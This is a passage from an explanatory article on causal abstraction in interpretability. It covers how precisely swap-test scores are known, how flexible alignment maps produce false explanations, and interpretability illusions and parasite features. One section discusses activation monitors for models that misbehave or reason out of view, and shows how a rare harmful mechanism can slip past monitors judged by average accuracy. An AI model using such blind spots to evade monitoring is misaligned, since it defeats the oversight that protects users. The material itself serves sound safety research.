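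They also trained the model to evaluate true-or-false expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. When they required every swap to succeed, no single story covered more than about half of the inputs, but two combinations of stories covered 75% and 88%. When they required only 80% of swaps to succeed, each story covered all the inputs on its own. A researcher who accepts some failed swaps can therefore claim that a story covers more inputs than one who requires every swap to succeed.

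The large sets of inputs with no failures suggest that many of the failures have a pattern. But the search selects those sets based on which swaps succeed, and it doesn't explain what the inputs in a set have in common. The search could also make a wrong alignment look perfect. On the small network, the claim about h1 holds without exception for the 12 inputs whose first pair isn't (0, 1). The other four inputs all have the same first pair, so swaps among them never change B1, and even an inert unit scores 100%. A combined story could therefore cover all 16 inputs perfectly without revealing that h1 and h2 work together. Swaps between the two sets would expose the problem.

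Some failures in a large network may have no useful pattern. If two answers are nearly tied, many small influences from elsewhere in the layer could push the result either way. The only way to tell whether the failures have a pattern is to look at them, which requires a report of which swaps failed as well as how many. For example, Llama's answer of 114 instead of 14 was too specific an error to dismiss as noise.

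### How precisely anyone knows the score

A large network has far too many possible swaps to try them all, so a published IIA is an estimate from a sample. Asiaee (2026) applies standard statistics to such scores under the name Certified Interventional Fidelity. The first step is to state which inputs and interventions the score is supposed to cover, and to draw the sample from them. For n swaps chosen in this way, the true score is, with 95% confidence, within this distance of the measured one:

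√( ln(40) / 2n )

With 100 swaps, the margin is almost 14 percentage points, so a measured 69% could mean a true value anywhere from 55% to 83%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes 738 swaps, and reducing it to 1 point takes more than 18,000.

This formula works only if the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance. A researcher who checks the score as it comes in, and stops when it looks good, will tend to overstate it. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid no matter how often the researcher checks or when they stop. One version narrows faster when the results vary little. If a researcher tries many stories and reports the best, the ranges have to be wider still, because the best score is partly luck.

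Asiaee tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The high-level story was a smaller network that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of those units had a 10% chance of being part of a swap, the smaller network agreed with the original 99% of the time. The faster method needed 64 swaps to certify a score of at least 90%, while the simpler one needed 1,141.

But when each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, agreement fell to 69%, and none of the reduced networks reached 90%. At this swap rate, measured agreement also depended on how outputs were compared. In a separate test, counting matching predictions gave 67%, while a score based on KL divergence gave 58%, a difference too large to be explained by sampling. With swap chances of 20% or less, the two measures did not detectably differ.

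Researchers can also concentrate on swaps they expect to fail, then give those swaps less weight so that the final score still describes the original mix. In Asiaee's tests, this method was better at finding failures but needed more swaps to certify a high score, 131 instead of 64 in one case.

Asiaee acknowledges that the guarantee covers the agreement rate, not whether the causal story is correct. In the small network, the claim that h1 carries B1 by itself is false, even though we can try every swap and so the 69% for h1 has no sampling error.

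### How much error is acceptable

Interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have recently turned away from trying to explain networks completely. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms in full, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it now focuses more on safety work that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey cites the practical need to find out why models have misbehaved and to monitor their activations directly, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

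In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, good alignments would be much easier to find, but a short causal story still wouldn't be exact, because a story with three variables leaves out most of what the neurons do.

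The acceptable error depends on what someone wants to do with the story. Rounding down to the nearest 10 is fine for planning a budget of thousands, but useless for checking change in a shop. The two uses that Lindsey describes also have different requirements. An investigator who wants to know why a model misbehaved on one occasion needs a story that holds for that input and close variations on it, and the story's IIA over all other inputs hardly matters.

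A monitor has to work on inputs that nobody has seen yet, including rare ones. Suppose a model behaves harmfully on one input in 1,000, through a mechanism that the story leaves out. The story could fail on every one of those inputs and still be right 99.9% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 inputs would have a 37% chance of including no harmful case. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for a monitor, and the researcher needs to score the harmful cases separately or search for the worst failures.

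## How much freedom the alignment map may have

An alignment map is an invertible change of coordinates on the network's activations, and in DAS it is a rotation. A researcher who gets a low IIA can look for a better story, or keep the story and try a more flexible map. Maps that can stretch and bend the activation space as well as rotate it will fit more stories. But if researchers allow every invertible map, almost any story that gives the right answers will fit perfectly, whatever steps the network actually takes. Philosophers met this problem decades ago, when they tried to say what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

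### Rocks that compute

In 1967 Putnam proposed that an object performs a computation when we can pair the object's states with the computation's states so that the paired states occur in the same order. In 1988 he argued that almost anything meets this condition.

A traffic light goes from red to green to amber and back to red. A rock slowly warming in the sun is never in exactly the same state twice. If we call the rock's states over six seconds r1 to r6, and define "red" as "r1 or r4", "green" as "r2 or r5" and "amber" as "r3 or r6", the rock goes through the traffic light's states in the right order. The same trick works for any other sequence. In 1992 John Searle argued in a similar way that the wall behind him was running a word processor.

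The trick relies on two gaps in the condition. The condition covers only what happened, not what the rock would have done in other circumstances, and it treats each state as a single label with no internal structure. David Chalmers closed both gaps in 1996. He treats a computation's state as a list of components and requires a separate physical part for each one. The parts must also affect one another as the computation's rules require, even in combinations that never occur. The rock doesn't meet these requirements because it has no separate parts that would respond in the right way if someone changed them.

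Causal abstraction has both of Chalmers's ingredients, since variables correspond to parts and interventions test what would have happened otherwise. Geiger and colleagues turn this into a principle they call "no computation without abstraction", which holds that a system implements a computation only if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system, possibly after an invertible translation into new variables. They then ask whether Putnam's problem could return in a stronger form.

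### Any algorithm in any network that solves the task

It does come back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow every invertible map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem covers swaps, including swaps whose replacement values come from a run that someone has already altered. It has five assumptions:

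- **The inputs form a countable set**, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts, which are finite strings of symbols, and of digital images.
- **Different inputs always give different activations**, in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights has this property with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.
- **Every answer is reachable from every layer.** For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations must produce it. Some language models could break this rule in theory, but it seems to hold in practice.
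- **The network is big enough.** It needs a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that come in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- **The network solves the task.**

The hand-built same/different network doesn't meet the second assumption, so a rival story about it can fail under every map. Suppose the rival story is that the network compares item 1 with item 3, and item 2 with item 4. Items 1 and 3 match in the input (0, 0, 0, 0) but not in (1, 1, 0, 0), so swapping in the variable for whether they match should give opposite answers depending on which input it comes from. But both inputs set all four h units to 0, so no map can give that variable different values for the two inputs.

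Now add four idle units to the first layer, which copy the four inputs and which no later unit reads. The network behaves just as before, but its first layer now has different activations for all sixteen inputs. That is enough to build a map under which the rival story is perfect:

1. Number the inputs from 0 to 15. The layer now has eight units, so the map gives it eight new coordinates. For each input, make all eight coordinates equal to the input's number.
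2. Assign the first coordinate to "items 1 and 3 match" and the second to "items 2 and 4 match". We can read either variable by looking up the number.
3. Make a swap. If the base is (0, 0, 0, 0), which is number 0, and the source is (1, 1, 0, 0), which is number 12, the new coordinates are 12 followed by seven 0s. No input produces this combination, so we are free to decide which activations it stands for.
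4. Work out what the rival story predicts. Items 1 and 3 now differ while items 2 and 4 match, so the answer should be "no". Choose activations that make the later layers output "no", such as h = (1, 0, 0, 0), and give the idle units some value that no input gives them, such as 0.37.

We then do the same for every other possible swap, using new values for the idle units each time to keep the map invertible. The general proof follows the same plan, one layer at a time. It also works for a countably infinite set of inputs, because such a set always leaves some real numbers unused.

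After this, every swap matches the rival story's predictions, because we wrote those predictions into the map. The network contributes only the last step, from h = (1, 0, 0, 0) to "no". Sofia similarly protected her causal model by deciding what counted as an intervention after seeing whether the result suited her.

### What flexible maps do in practice

It may be impossible to find a map like this by training, so Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The simplest leaves the neurons as they are, and the researchers search for the best ones to swap. The next is a rotation, as in DAS. The most flexible is a RevNet, a neural network in which every step can be undone. Making it wider or deeper makes it more flexible.

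They began with the same/different task that Geiger, Wu and colleagues had used, and with networks that were more than 99% accurate. With rotations, the story with B1 and B2 did much worse in the third layer than in the first, as in the earlier work. It would be natural to conclude that the network had already combined the two relations by then. With RevNets, the story scored almost perfectly in all three layers, so the evidence about where the network does what disappeared. RevNets also reached more than 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%. (This was the best of five attempts.)

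Another experiment is more worrying, because Sutter and colleagues knew which causal story was right. The task uses three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the second pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. One algorithm checks whether pairs 1 and 2 both match and whether pairs 2 and 3 both match, and returns "yes" if either check succeeds. Another checks whether pair 2 matches and whether at least one of pairs 1 and 3 matches, and returns "yes" if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to store the first algorithm's variables in their second layer, and others to store the second algorithm's. They then used swaps in that layer to test both stories on each network.

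| What the network learned to store | IIA of the true story, with a rotation | IIA of the other story, with a rotation | With a RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 and 2 match", "2 and 3 match" | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference between the stories |
| "2 matches", "1 or 3 matches" | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% for both stories |

The rotation identified the true story both times, and the RevNet couldn't.

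The language model experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". In the causal story, a single variable records which name is repeated, and the model answers with the other one. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, yet models of every size reached an IIA of 100% before training, when their weights were still random.

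The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they can't do the task. Using the same input as both base and source is also a quick way to detect them. The swap then leaves every activation unchanged under any invertible map, so the model gives its ordinary answer. An untrained model's ordinary answer is often wrong, so it would fail many of these swaps. If it scores perfectly on other pairs, that shows the map has learned the task, because the model can't do it.

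Testing on new names also distinguished the trained model from the untrained one. The original test sentences were new, but their names had appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested on completely different names, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the RevNet still scored 100% and a rotation did reasonably well. This suggests that the untrained model's map had memorised facts about particular names, so testing on new inputs is an important check on any alignment.

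Simpler maps also became sufficient for the 410-million-parameter model as it trained. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training began. RevNets with one or two layers reached that level only later. Rotations came close to it only by the end of training, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

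RevNets failed to fit one causal story in the same/different network. For the story whose only variable is the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50%, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues looked for inputs with identical activations, which would have explained the failure, and found none among 1,280,000 random inputs. But when they trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it reached 99% on those examples. The activations contained the information, but the RevNet was too small to use it for more than a few cases.

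The distances between activations help explain why. Among the raw inputs, the closest two with the same values of B1 and B2 were about half as far apart as the closest two with different values. By the third layer, they were about 45 times closer together. The network had produced nearly identical activations for inputs that differed only in their objects, so a map would need extreme precision to separate them again. The theorem applies as long as the activations differ at all, but training a map requires differences large enough to use.

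### Allowing only linear maps

The most common reply is to go back to allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts in directions or linear subspaces of activation space. There is good reason to expect something like this, because each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so a variable that lies along a direction is easy for the next layer to use.

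Linear methods have also worked well. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used them to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness, grammar and other tasks. These studies are good evidence that many variables are linear, but because they assumed linearity, they could easily have missed any that weren't.

Some supposed counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis are weaker than they look. Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix. But a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate a plane as easily as a single direction. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argued in 2024 that the hypothesis is about features combining by addition and scaling, so a feature can have several dimensions. The month variables that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama fit this version, since each took up as many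 as 16 dimensions and a rotation was enough to swap them.

Other evidence comes from probes. In 2021, Jennifer White and colleagues recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better with a non-linear probe than with a linear one that had the same number of parameters. But a probe can't show which form of the information the model uses. Apparent non-linearity can also result from the choice of labels. Researchers first reported that a model trained on the board game Othello stored the board non-linearly, but later work found a linear version by recording whether each piece belonged to the current player instead of whether it was black or white.

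The clearest exception is in small recurrent networks that Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained in 2024 to repeat sequences of symbols. Each symbol had its own direction, and the symbol's position in the sequence determined the size of the activation along that direction. Suppose each position's contribution is a tenth of the previous one's. If "a" is the first and third symbol, the activation along the "a" direction is 1.01. To remove just the third symbol, we have to change only the third digit of that number. A rotation can't do this, because all the digits are encoded along the same direction.

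In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence of non-linear encoding in neural networks generally. The competition entry that improved DAS with a non-linear step also suggests non-linear encoding, though the RevNet results are a reason not to infer too much from a higher score. On balance, linear maps are a sensible default for language models, but failing to find a variable with a linear map is weak evidence that the variable is missing.

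We can try this rule on M*, Geiger and colleagues' name for the circuit in which D1 is idle and D2 alone supplies the answer. The contrived translation of M* into the same/different story renames D1 as B1 and sets B2 to 1 when D1 and D2 are equal.

A linear map can't do the same. Suppose D1 and D2 are activations, and the output counts as "yes" when D2 is above 0.5. Under a linear map, how much a swap changes D2 depends only on the difference between the source's activations and the base's. If D1 is 0 in the base and 1 in the source, and D2 is the same in both, the swap changes D2 by the same amount whether D2 started at 0 or at 1. But in the story, changing B1 always reverses the answer, so D2 would have to go up when it starts at 0 and down when it starts at 1.

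The linear rule therefore excludes M* and keeps the hand-built network, whose alignment uses the neurons as they are. Both results seem right. But the rule gives the wrong result for the recurrent networks, because they actually use the non-linear code.

The rule also leaves open which linear maps to allow. A rotation preserves all distances, while other linear maps can stretch some directions enormously. Sun and Toneva limit the size of the linear maps in their definition of a network's representations, so that the maps can't magnify faint signals. *Parasite Features* shows that even a linear map can pass a swap test for the wrong reason, by joining two unrelated directions.

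### Charging for complexity

Another reply is to allow non-linear maps but count their complexity against them. Researchers who used probes had the same argument several years earlier, because a powerful enough probe can memorise the right labels instead of finding them in the activations. They proposed several remedies:

- In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang trained the same kind of probe on random labels as a control. If it does well on those too, its success on the real labels doesn't mean much.
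- In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues reported the best accuracy at each level of complexity, instead of a single score.
- In the same year, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measured how short a description of the labels could be, given the activations, and counted the cost of describing the probe as well.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) say this debate was never settled, and they think the same problem now arises in causal abstraction. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network uses, but without that restriction we have no principled way to decide how much extra complexity to accept for a higher score. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma and advise researchers to decide case by case, using linear maps where they have reason to think the variable is linear.

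Reporting scores at several levels of map complexity is still much better than reporting one. The eight-layer RevNet gave the 410-million-parameter model almost the same score before and after training, so that score alone did not show whether the model had learned the task. The simplest map that worked, however, changed as the model learned. The scores for rotations followed the model's accuracy closely, but Sutter and colleagues couldn't formally justify concluding from this that the model's variable was linear, though they found it tempting. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have been learning part of the task too.

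M* is a problem for this approach because its translation is contrived but very simple. It leaves D1 unchanged and flips D2 whenever D1 is 0. A rotation of a layer with 16 neurons has 120 adjustable angles. If we measure complexity by counting adjustable numbers, the translation of M* is much simpler than the rotation used to find B1 and B2 in a trained network.

A control wouldn't reveal this problem either. D1 and D2 have the same values for (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), so no map can extract from them whether items 1 and 3 match, and most random labels would fail for the same kind of reason. The map would fit the same/different story and fail on the controls, as a genuine alignment should. Complexity penalties are designed to stop a map from memorising a large table of answers, but the map in M* needs only one comparison to supply the step that the circuit lacks.

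### Accepting the result

The remaining option is to accept the theorem and ask whether it matters. Geiger and colleagues partly take this view. They start from the interventionist idea that we should be able to use a causal explanation to control a system and work out what would happen if things were different. By that standard, even a contrived map does well, because every intervention on the story has a counterpart in the network that produces the predicted result. The control is also modular, meaning we can set one variable and leave the others as they were.

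They compare the theorem to older results that researchers have usually welcomed. In 1970, for example, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Such results let us infer something about a system's internal structure from its good performance, but not what form that structure takes. Similarly, we could read the proof by Sutter and colleagues as a method, though often not a practical one, for controlling any network in terms of any suitable algorithm.

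Geiger and colleagues also consider adding a condition, such as requiring the map to be "natural" or the network's parts to represent the right things. They point out that either condition would have to come from outside the interventionist account. Their own test for representation doesn't exclude M*. The test requires that something in the system carries information about a property, that the system uses the information, and that the information can be wrong. They think B1 in M* passes if we identify it with an operation on the circuit rather than the value of any one variable.

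That operation is the strange one that holds D1 fixed and rewires D2. If someone has already set B2, the operation has to make D2 a constant instead. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between two models doesn't tell us where the low-level model represents each high-level variable. In M*, B2 exists only as a relation between D1 and D2, so it has no single location.

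A swap shows how the control works. The base input is (1, 0, 1, 1) and the source input is (0, 0, 1, 0). The right answer to both is "no", so D2 is 0 in both runs. After translation, the base has B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, and the source has B1 = 1. Copying the source's B1 into the base makes both of the base's variables 1. D2 is 1 exactly when B1 and B2 are equal, so translating back to the circuit writes a 1 into D2. The output copies D2, and the answer becomes "yes", as the story predicts.

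The story's last step is to compare B1 with B2. In this swap, we made that comparison ourselves while translating back, and M* only copied the result. We did control the answer, but we could also have done that by simply overwriting it. The swap shows what we can make the circuit do, but it gives us no reason to think that the circuit compares B1 with B2 when we leave it alone. The map for the rival story has the same fault on a larger scale, because it looks up the answer to every swap in a table.

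Geiger and colleagues allow that we may want more from an explanation than control. They think that predicting what a system will do with unfamiliar inputs requires a map that fits how the system works, and that this could justify preferring linear maps for neural networks. They think the right restrictions may be quite different for brains.

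## When a swap works by a route the network does not use

Restricting alignment maps to rotations rules out the contrived translation of M*, but not every false alignment. A rotation can still pick out a direction that gets its information from one part of a network's activity and has its effect through another, even if the network never connects the two. Swaps along that direction then give the predicted answers by a route that ordinary runs don't use.

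### One direction made from two unrelated parts

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y. The network has three hidden units, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and computes y = 2·h2 + h3.

The unit h3 does the copying. The unit h1 also holds x, but it is called disconnected because nothing reads it. The unit h2 is called dormant because changing it would change the output, but it is 0 for every input.

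Suppose DAS returns r = (0.71, 0.71), halfway between h1 and h2, as the direction along which the network stores x. A swap along r does not change h3, so we only need to track h1 and h2. Let the base input be 1 and the source input be 5, so their activations (h1, h2) are (1, 0) and (5, 0).

1. The base's value along r is 0.71, and the source's is 3.54.
2. The swap moves the base along r by the difference, 2.83. This adds 2 to each coordinate and gives (3, 2).
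3. Since h3 is still 1, the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The proposal also predicts 5. Its prediction matches the network's output for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. But swapping h1 or h2 alone leaves the output at 1. The swap along r works only because it picks up a difference in h1 and writes half of it into h2.

### A direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "John and Mary went out, and John gave the drink to". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how the model completes these sentences. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use it to pick the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total that every part of the model reads from and adds to.

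Layer 8 also has a block of 3,072 neurons that seemed to contribute little to this task. The model reduces their activations to 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions affect nothing later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in this block and another in the residual stream just after it. They split each direction into a part that later components read and a part that they don't. (For the residual stream, they counted only the three heads that mainly use the signal.)

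They then measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction of 100% means the model favors neither name on average, and a larger reduction means it favors the wrong one.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the block's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 47% | 4% |
| Only the part of it that is read | 14% | 0.2% |
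| Only the part of it that is not read | 0% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| Only the part of it that is read | 128% | 63% |

Swapping the whole block's activations slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but swapping a single direction inside the block nearly halved that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the swap left out the part of the direction that later layers don't read, even though swapping that part alone did nothing. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect when its unread part was left out.

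Makelov and colleagues also found an even stronger direction when they gave the block random weights, so such a direction doesn't depend on anything the block has learned. It exists because of the block's position, where the neurons receive the signal from the residual stream and add their output back to it for later heads to read. The researchers expect to find similar directions in most blocks that lie between two communicating parts of a model.

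The same issue affects attempts to find where a model stores facts. In GPT-2 XL, a swap along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when the unread part of that direction was removed. Makelov and colleagues show that swaps like this are closely related to a popular way of editing facts, which makes a small change to a block's weights. This would explain why such edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, as Peter Hase and colleagues found. An edit is supposed to change the model, so it can use a dormant route without being faulty, but its success doesn't show where the fact was stored.

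### The reply, and what is still in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that using directions that later layers ignore is normal. A network's inputs and earlier weights determine the directions in which its activations vary, and there is no reason to expect these to exclude directions that the next layer ignores. A test that rejects every alignment with any such overlap will therefore reject good alignments too.

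They demonstrate this on the copying network. Its output weights are (0, 2, 1), so a change at right angles to them has no effect on the output. The direction of h3, (0, 0, 1), splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and an effective part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping along the effective part raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change, so even h3 is an illusion by that standard.

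The 20% figure comes from using the effective part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues instead describe swapping along the direction it spans, which requires first scaling it up to length 1.

| Direction | Output after full swap | Effective part, unstretched | Effective part, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Halfway between h1 and h2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

After stretching, h3 passes. It doesn't look worse, as a footnote in the reply wrongly predicted it would. But the misleading direction also passes, because this network has only one direction that affects its output. The test can't distinguish the misleading direction from the good one here, so much of the objection still holds.

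A deeper objection is that "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of coordinates. If we instead describe h1 and h2 by their sum and difference, the output is x − x + x, where the sum contributes the first x, the difference subtracts the second, and h3 adds the third. When x is 1, replacing the first copy with 5 gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description, the swap changes a real copy of x whose effect another copy normally cancels. Wu and colleagues see this as a case where several high-level stories are correct at once.

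Makelov and colleagues had already accepted that the distinction is artificial in the copying network. But they say a similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would have to mix the block's neurons with the residual stream, which has a different function. They also think it unlikely that so many blocks contain strong signals that almost exactly cancel.

The two sides also disagree about how impressive the GPT-2 result is. Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of 4% as a failure to find anything, and point out that a large reduction in a small preference need not change any answers. Makelov and colleagues argued in their original paper that one component rarely determines an answer alone, but that three components with this much effect would be enough to change it.

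The two groups agree about more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues got similar scores when they repeated the search, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the block, and both groups recommend more evidence than one successful swap. Geiger co-authored both the reply and the published version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

Swaps can't settle whether a signal counts as part of the mechanism if something else always cancels it, because descriptions that include the signal and descriptions that leave it out predict the same results. But we can explain why the network outputs x without two cancelling copies of x. A random block also contains such a direction, so finding one is almost no evidence of what a model has learned.

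### Activations outside the normal range

In the copying network, h2 is always 0 until a swap sets it to 2. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies the more general problem of interventions that produce activations unlike those in ordinary runs.

Suppose a network's activations always lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that, if the normal range of activations is convex, a point made by swapping coordinates is certain to stay inside it only when the range is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

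They then compared altered activations with ordinary ones for three methods: Boundless DAS on the price task in Alpaca, adding the average difference between two conditions, and rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder. All three moved the activations away from their normal distribution.

Some changes caused by a swap are harmless. A change has no later effect if the next layer doesn't respond to it, or if it alters only the size of a value and later layers use only the sign. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim. A change that leaves the final output the same might still disturb an intermediate step, which matters if the claim is about that step.

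Grant and colleagues call a change pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent in ordinary runs. Their example has four activations, a to d, which feed three units:

- u1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- u2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- u3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than 0, and "B" otherwise. Inputs in class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs in class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). Unit u3 is 0 for all of these inputs.

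To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Now u1 and u2 are 0 but u3 is 0.5. The network answers "A", as the researcher hoped, but only because of u3, which never contributes when the network normally answers "A".

The damage can also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", which depends partly on u3 and partly on a number supplied by the context. In ordinary runs, that number must exceed 1.25 for the network to switch from "A" to "C". After the intervention, the network still answers "A" at 0.7 but switches to "C" at 0.8, so a researcher who tested only low values would think the intervention was safe.

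Their remedy adds a penalty to DAS training. For each swap, it penalises the distance between the swapped activations and the average of some ordinary activations that have the values the swap is meant to produce. On the Alpaca task, a small penalty brought the activations closer to normal without reducing IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty applied only to the directions being swapped reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The alignments trained with this version also worked better on classes left out of training.

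But an average of ordinary activations may not be ordinary. In the example with u3, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which makes all three units 0, so the network answers "B". A penalty that pulled swaps towards this average would pull them towards the wrong answer. Grant and colleagues present the method as a first step. They say it can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, and that smaller changes can still activate hidden pathways.

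### Parasite features

A swap can also use an unrelated route without leaving the normal range. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe false alignments that combine two directions:

- A **discriminative direction** separates inputs that have some property from inputs that don't.
- A **steering direction** changes the output when someone moves the activations along it.

The model may use the discriminative direction for something else, unlike the disconnected direction in the copying network. The steering direction need not be dormant either. The alignment is false because the model doesn't use the discriminative direction to set the steering direction.

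The first example comes from grammar. A language model should use a subject's number to choose between "is" and "are", and its gender to choose between "he" and "she". In a nonsensical causal story, gender determines the verb instead, so that "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". A competent model of English doesn't work like this, but it may well have one direction for gender and another that affects verb number, and an alignment map can join them.

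A general invertible linear map makes it easier than a rotation does for a swap to work by a route the network does not use. With a rotation, the swap has to read a difference and write it along the same direction, whereas a general linear map lets it read the difference along one direction, scale it, and write it along another.

Suppose masculine subjects have gender values from −1.1 to −0.9, and feminine subjects from 0.9 to 1.1. A number value below −1 gives "is" and one above 1 gives "are". All the subjects are singular and have a number value of −2. The map makes each swap add twice the difference in gender to the number value. Swapping from a feminine subject to a masculine one raises the number value by at least 3.6, to 1.6 or more, so "is" becomes "are". Swapping from one masculine subject to another changes it by at most 0.4, so the verb stays "is".

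Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists under three conditions:

1. **Steering:** There is a direction along which values above some threshold always give one output, and values below minus that threshold give the other.
2. **Discrimination:** There is a direction along which the two groups of inputs lie on opposite sides of 0, each at least some minimum distance away.
3. **Separation:** The two directions don't lie on the same line, and the groups are compact enough that swaps between them cross the steering threshold while swaps within them don't.

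The exact form of the third condition is:

gap / spread > (largest value + threshold) / (2 × minimum distance)

The spread is the widest difference within a group along the discriminative direction. The other terms on the left, and those in the numerator on the right, concern the steering direction. The gap is the smallest distance from an ordinary activation to the threshold, and the largest value is an absolute value. In the example, the left side is 1 / 0.2 = 5 and the right side is (2 + 1) / 1.8, about 1.7. Any multiplier between these two numbers will work.

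Sutter and colleagues also prove a version for rotations, but its conditions are stricter because a rotation can't amplify a difference. In this example, the minimum distance would have to be more than 3, but it is only 0.9.

The proof also requires the network to match the story when nobody intervenes, a condition the theorem doesn't state. Otherwise, swapping an input with itself exposes the mismatch. For example, a sentence about a woman would keep its "is" after such a swap, but the gender story predicts "are".

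### Gender and verbs, carrying and tens

Sutter and colleagues tested the gender story on Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters. They used a map that rotates the whole layer and then applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. Swaps along one of the two coordinates greatly raised the probability of the verb forms that the gender story calls for, with the strongest effect in layer 4. Plain rotations had some effect but were less consistent.

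The experiment measured changes in the relative probability of the two verb forms, and the target was no change when both subjects had the same gender. It therefore shows that a swap can use gender to shift that probability in a chosen direction, but not that the whole causal story would pass an ordinary swap test. The story can't pass that test in a model that outputs "the woman is".

The extra flexibility wasn't always necessary. In Qwen2-1.5B, the richer map changed the odds about 17-fold at best, compared with 8-fold for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did slightly better, at about 13-fold compared with 12-fold for the richer map.

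A false alignment for the gender story does little harm, because nobody would propose that story seriously. Addition is a more realistic case. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens column. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests for this carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but searching with rotations failed to find it. If the variable exists, replacing its value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

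The slightly richer map made these swaps work in layer 20, with at least 96.6% accuracy on new problems. Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the carry has been found, even though this result would meet the usual standard.

First, the same method could make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, also with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible algorithm changes a sum by 7 because of a carry. Since the method works equally well with 7 and 10, its success with 10 gives no particular reason to believe that the network's own carry changes the answer by 10.

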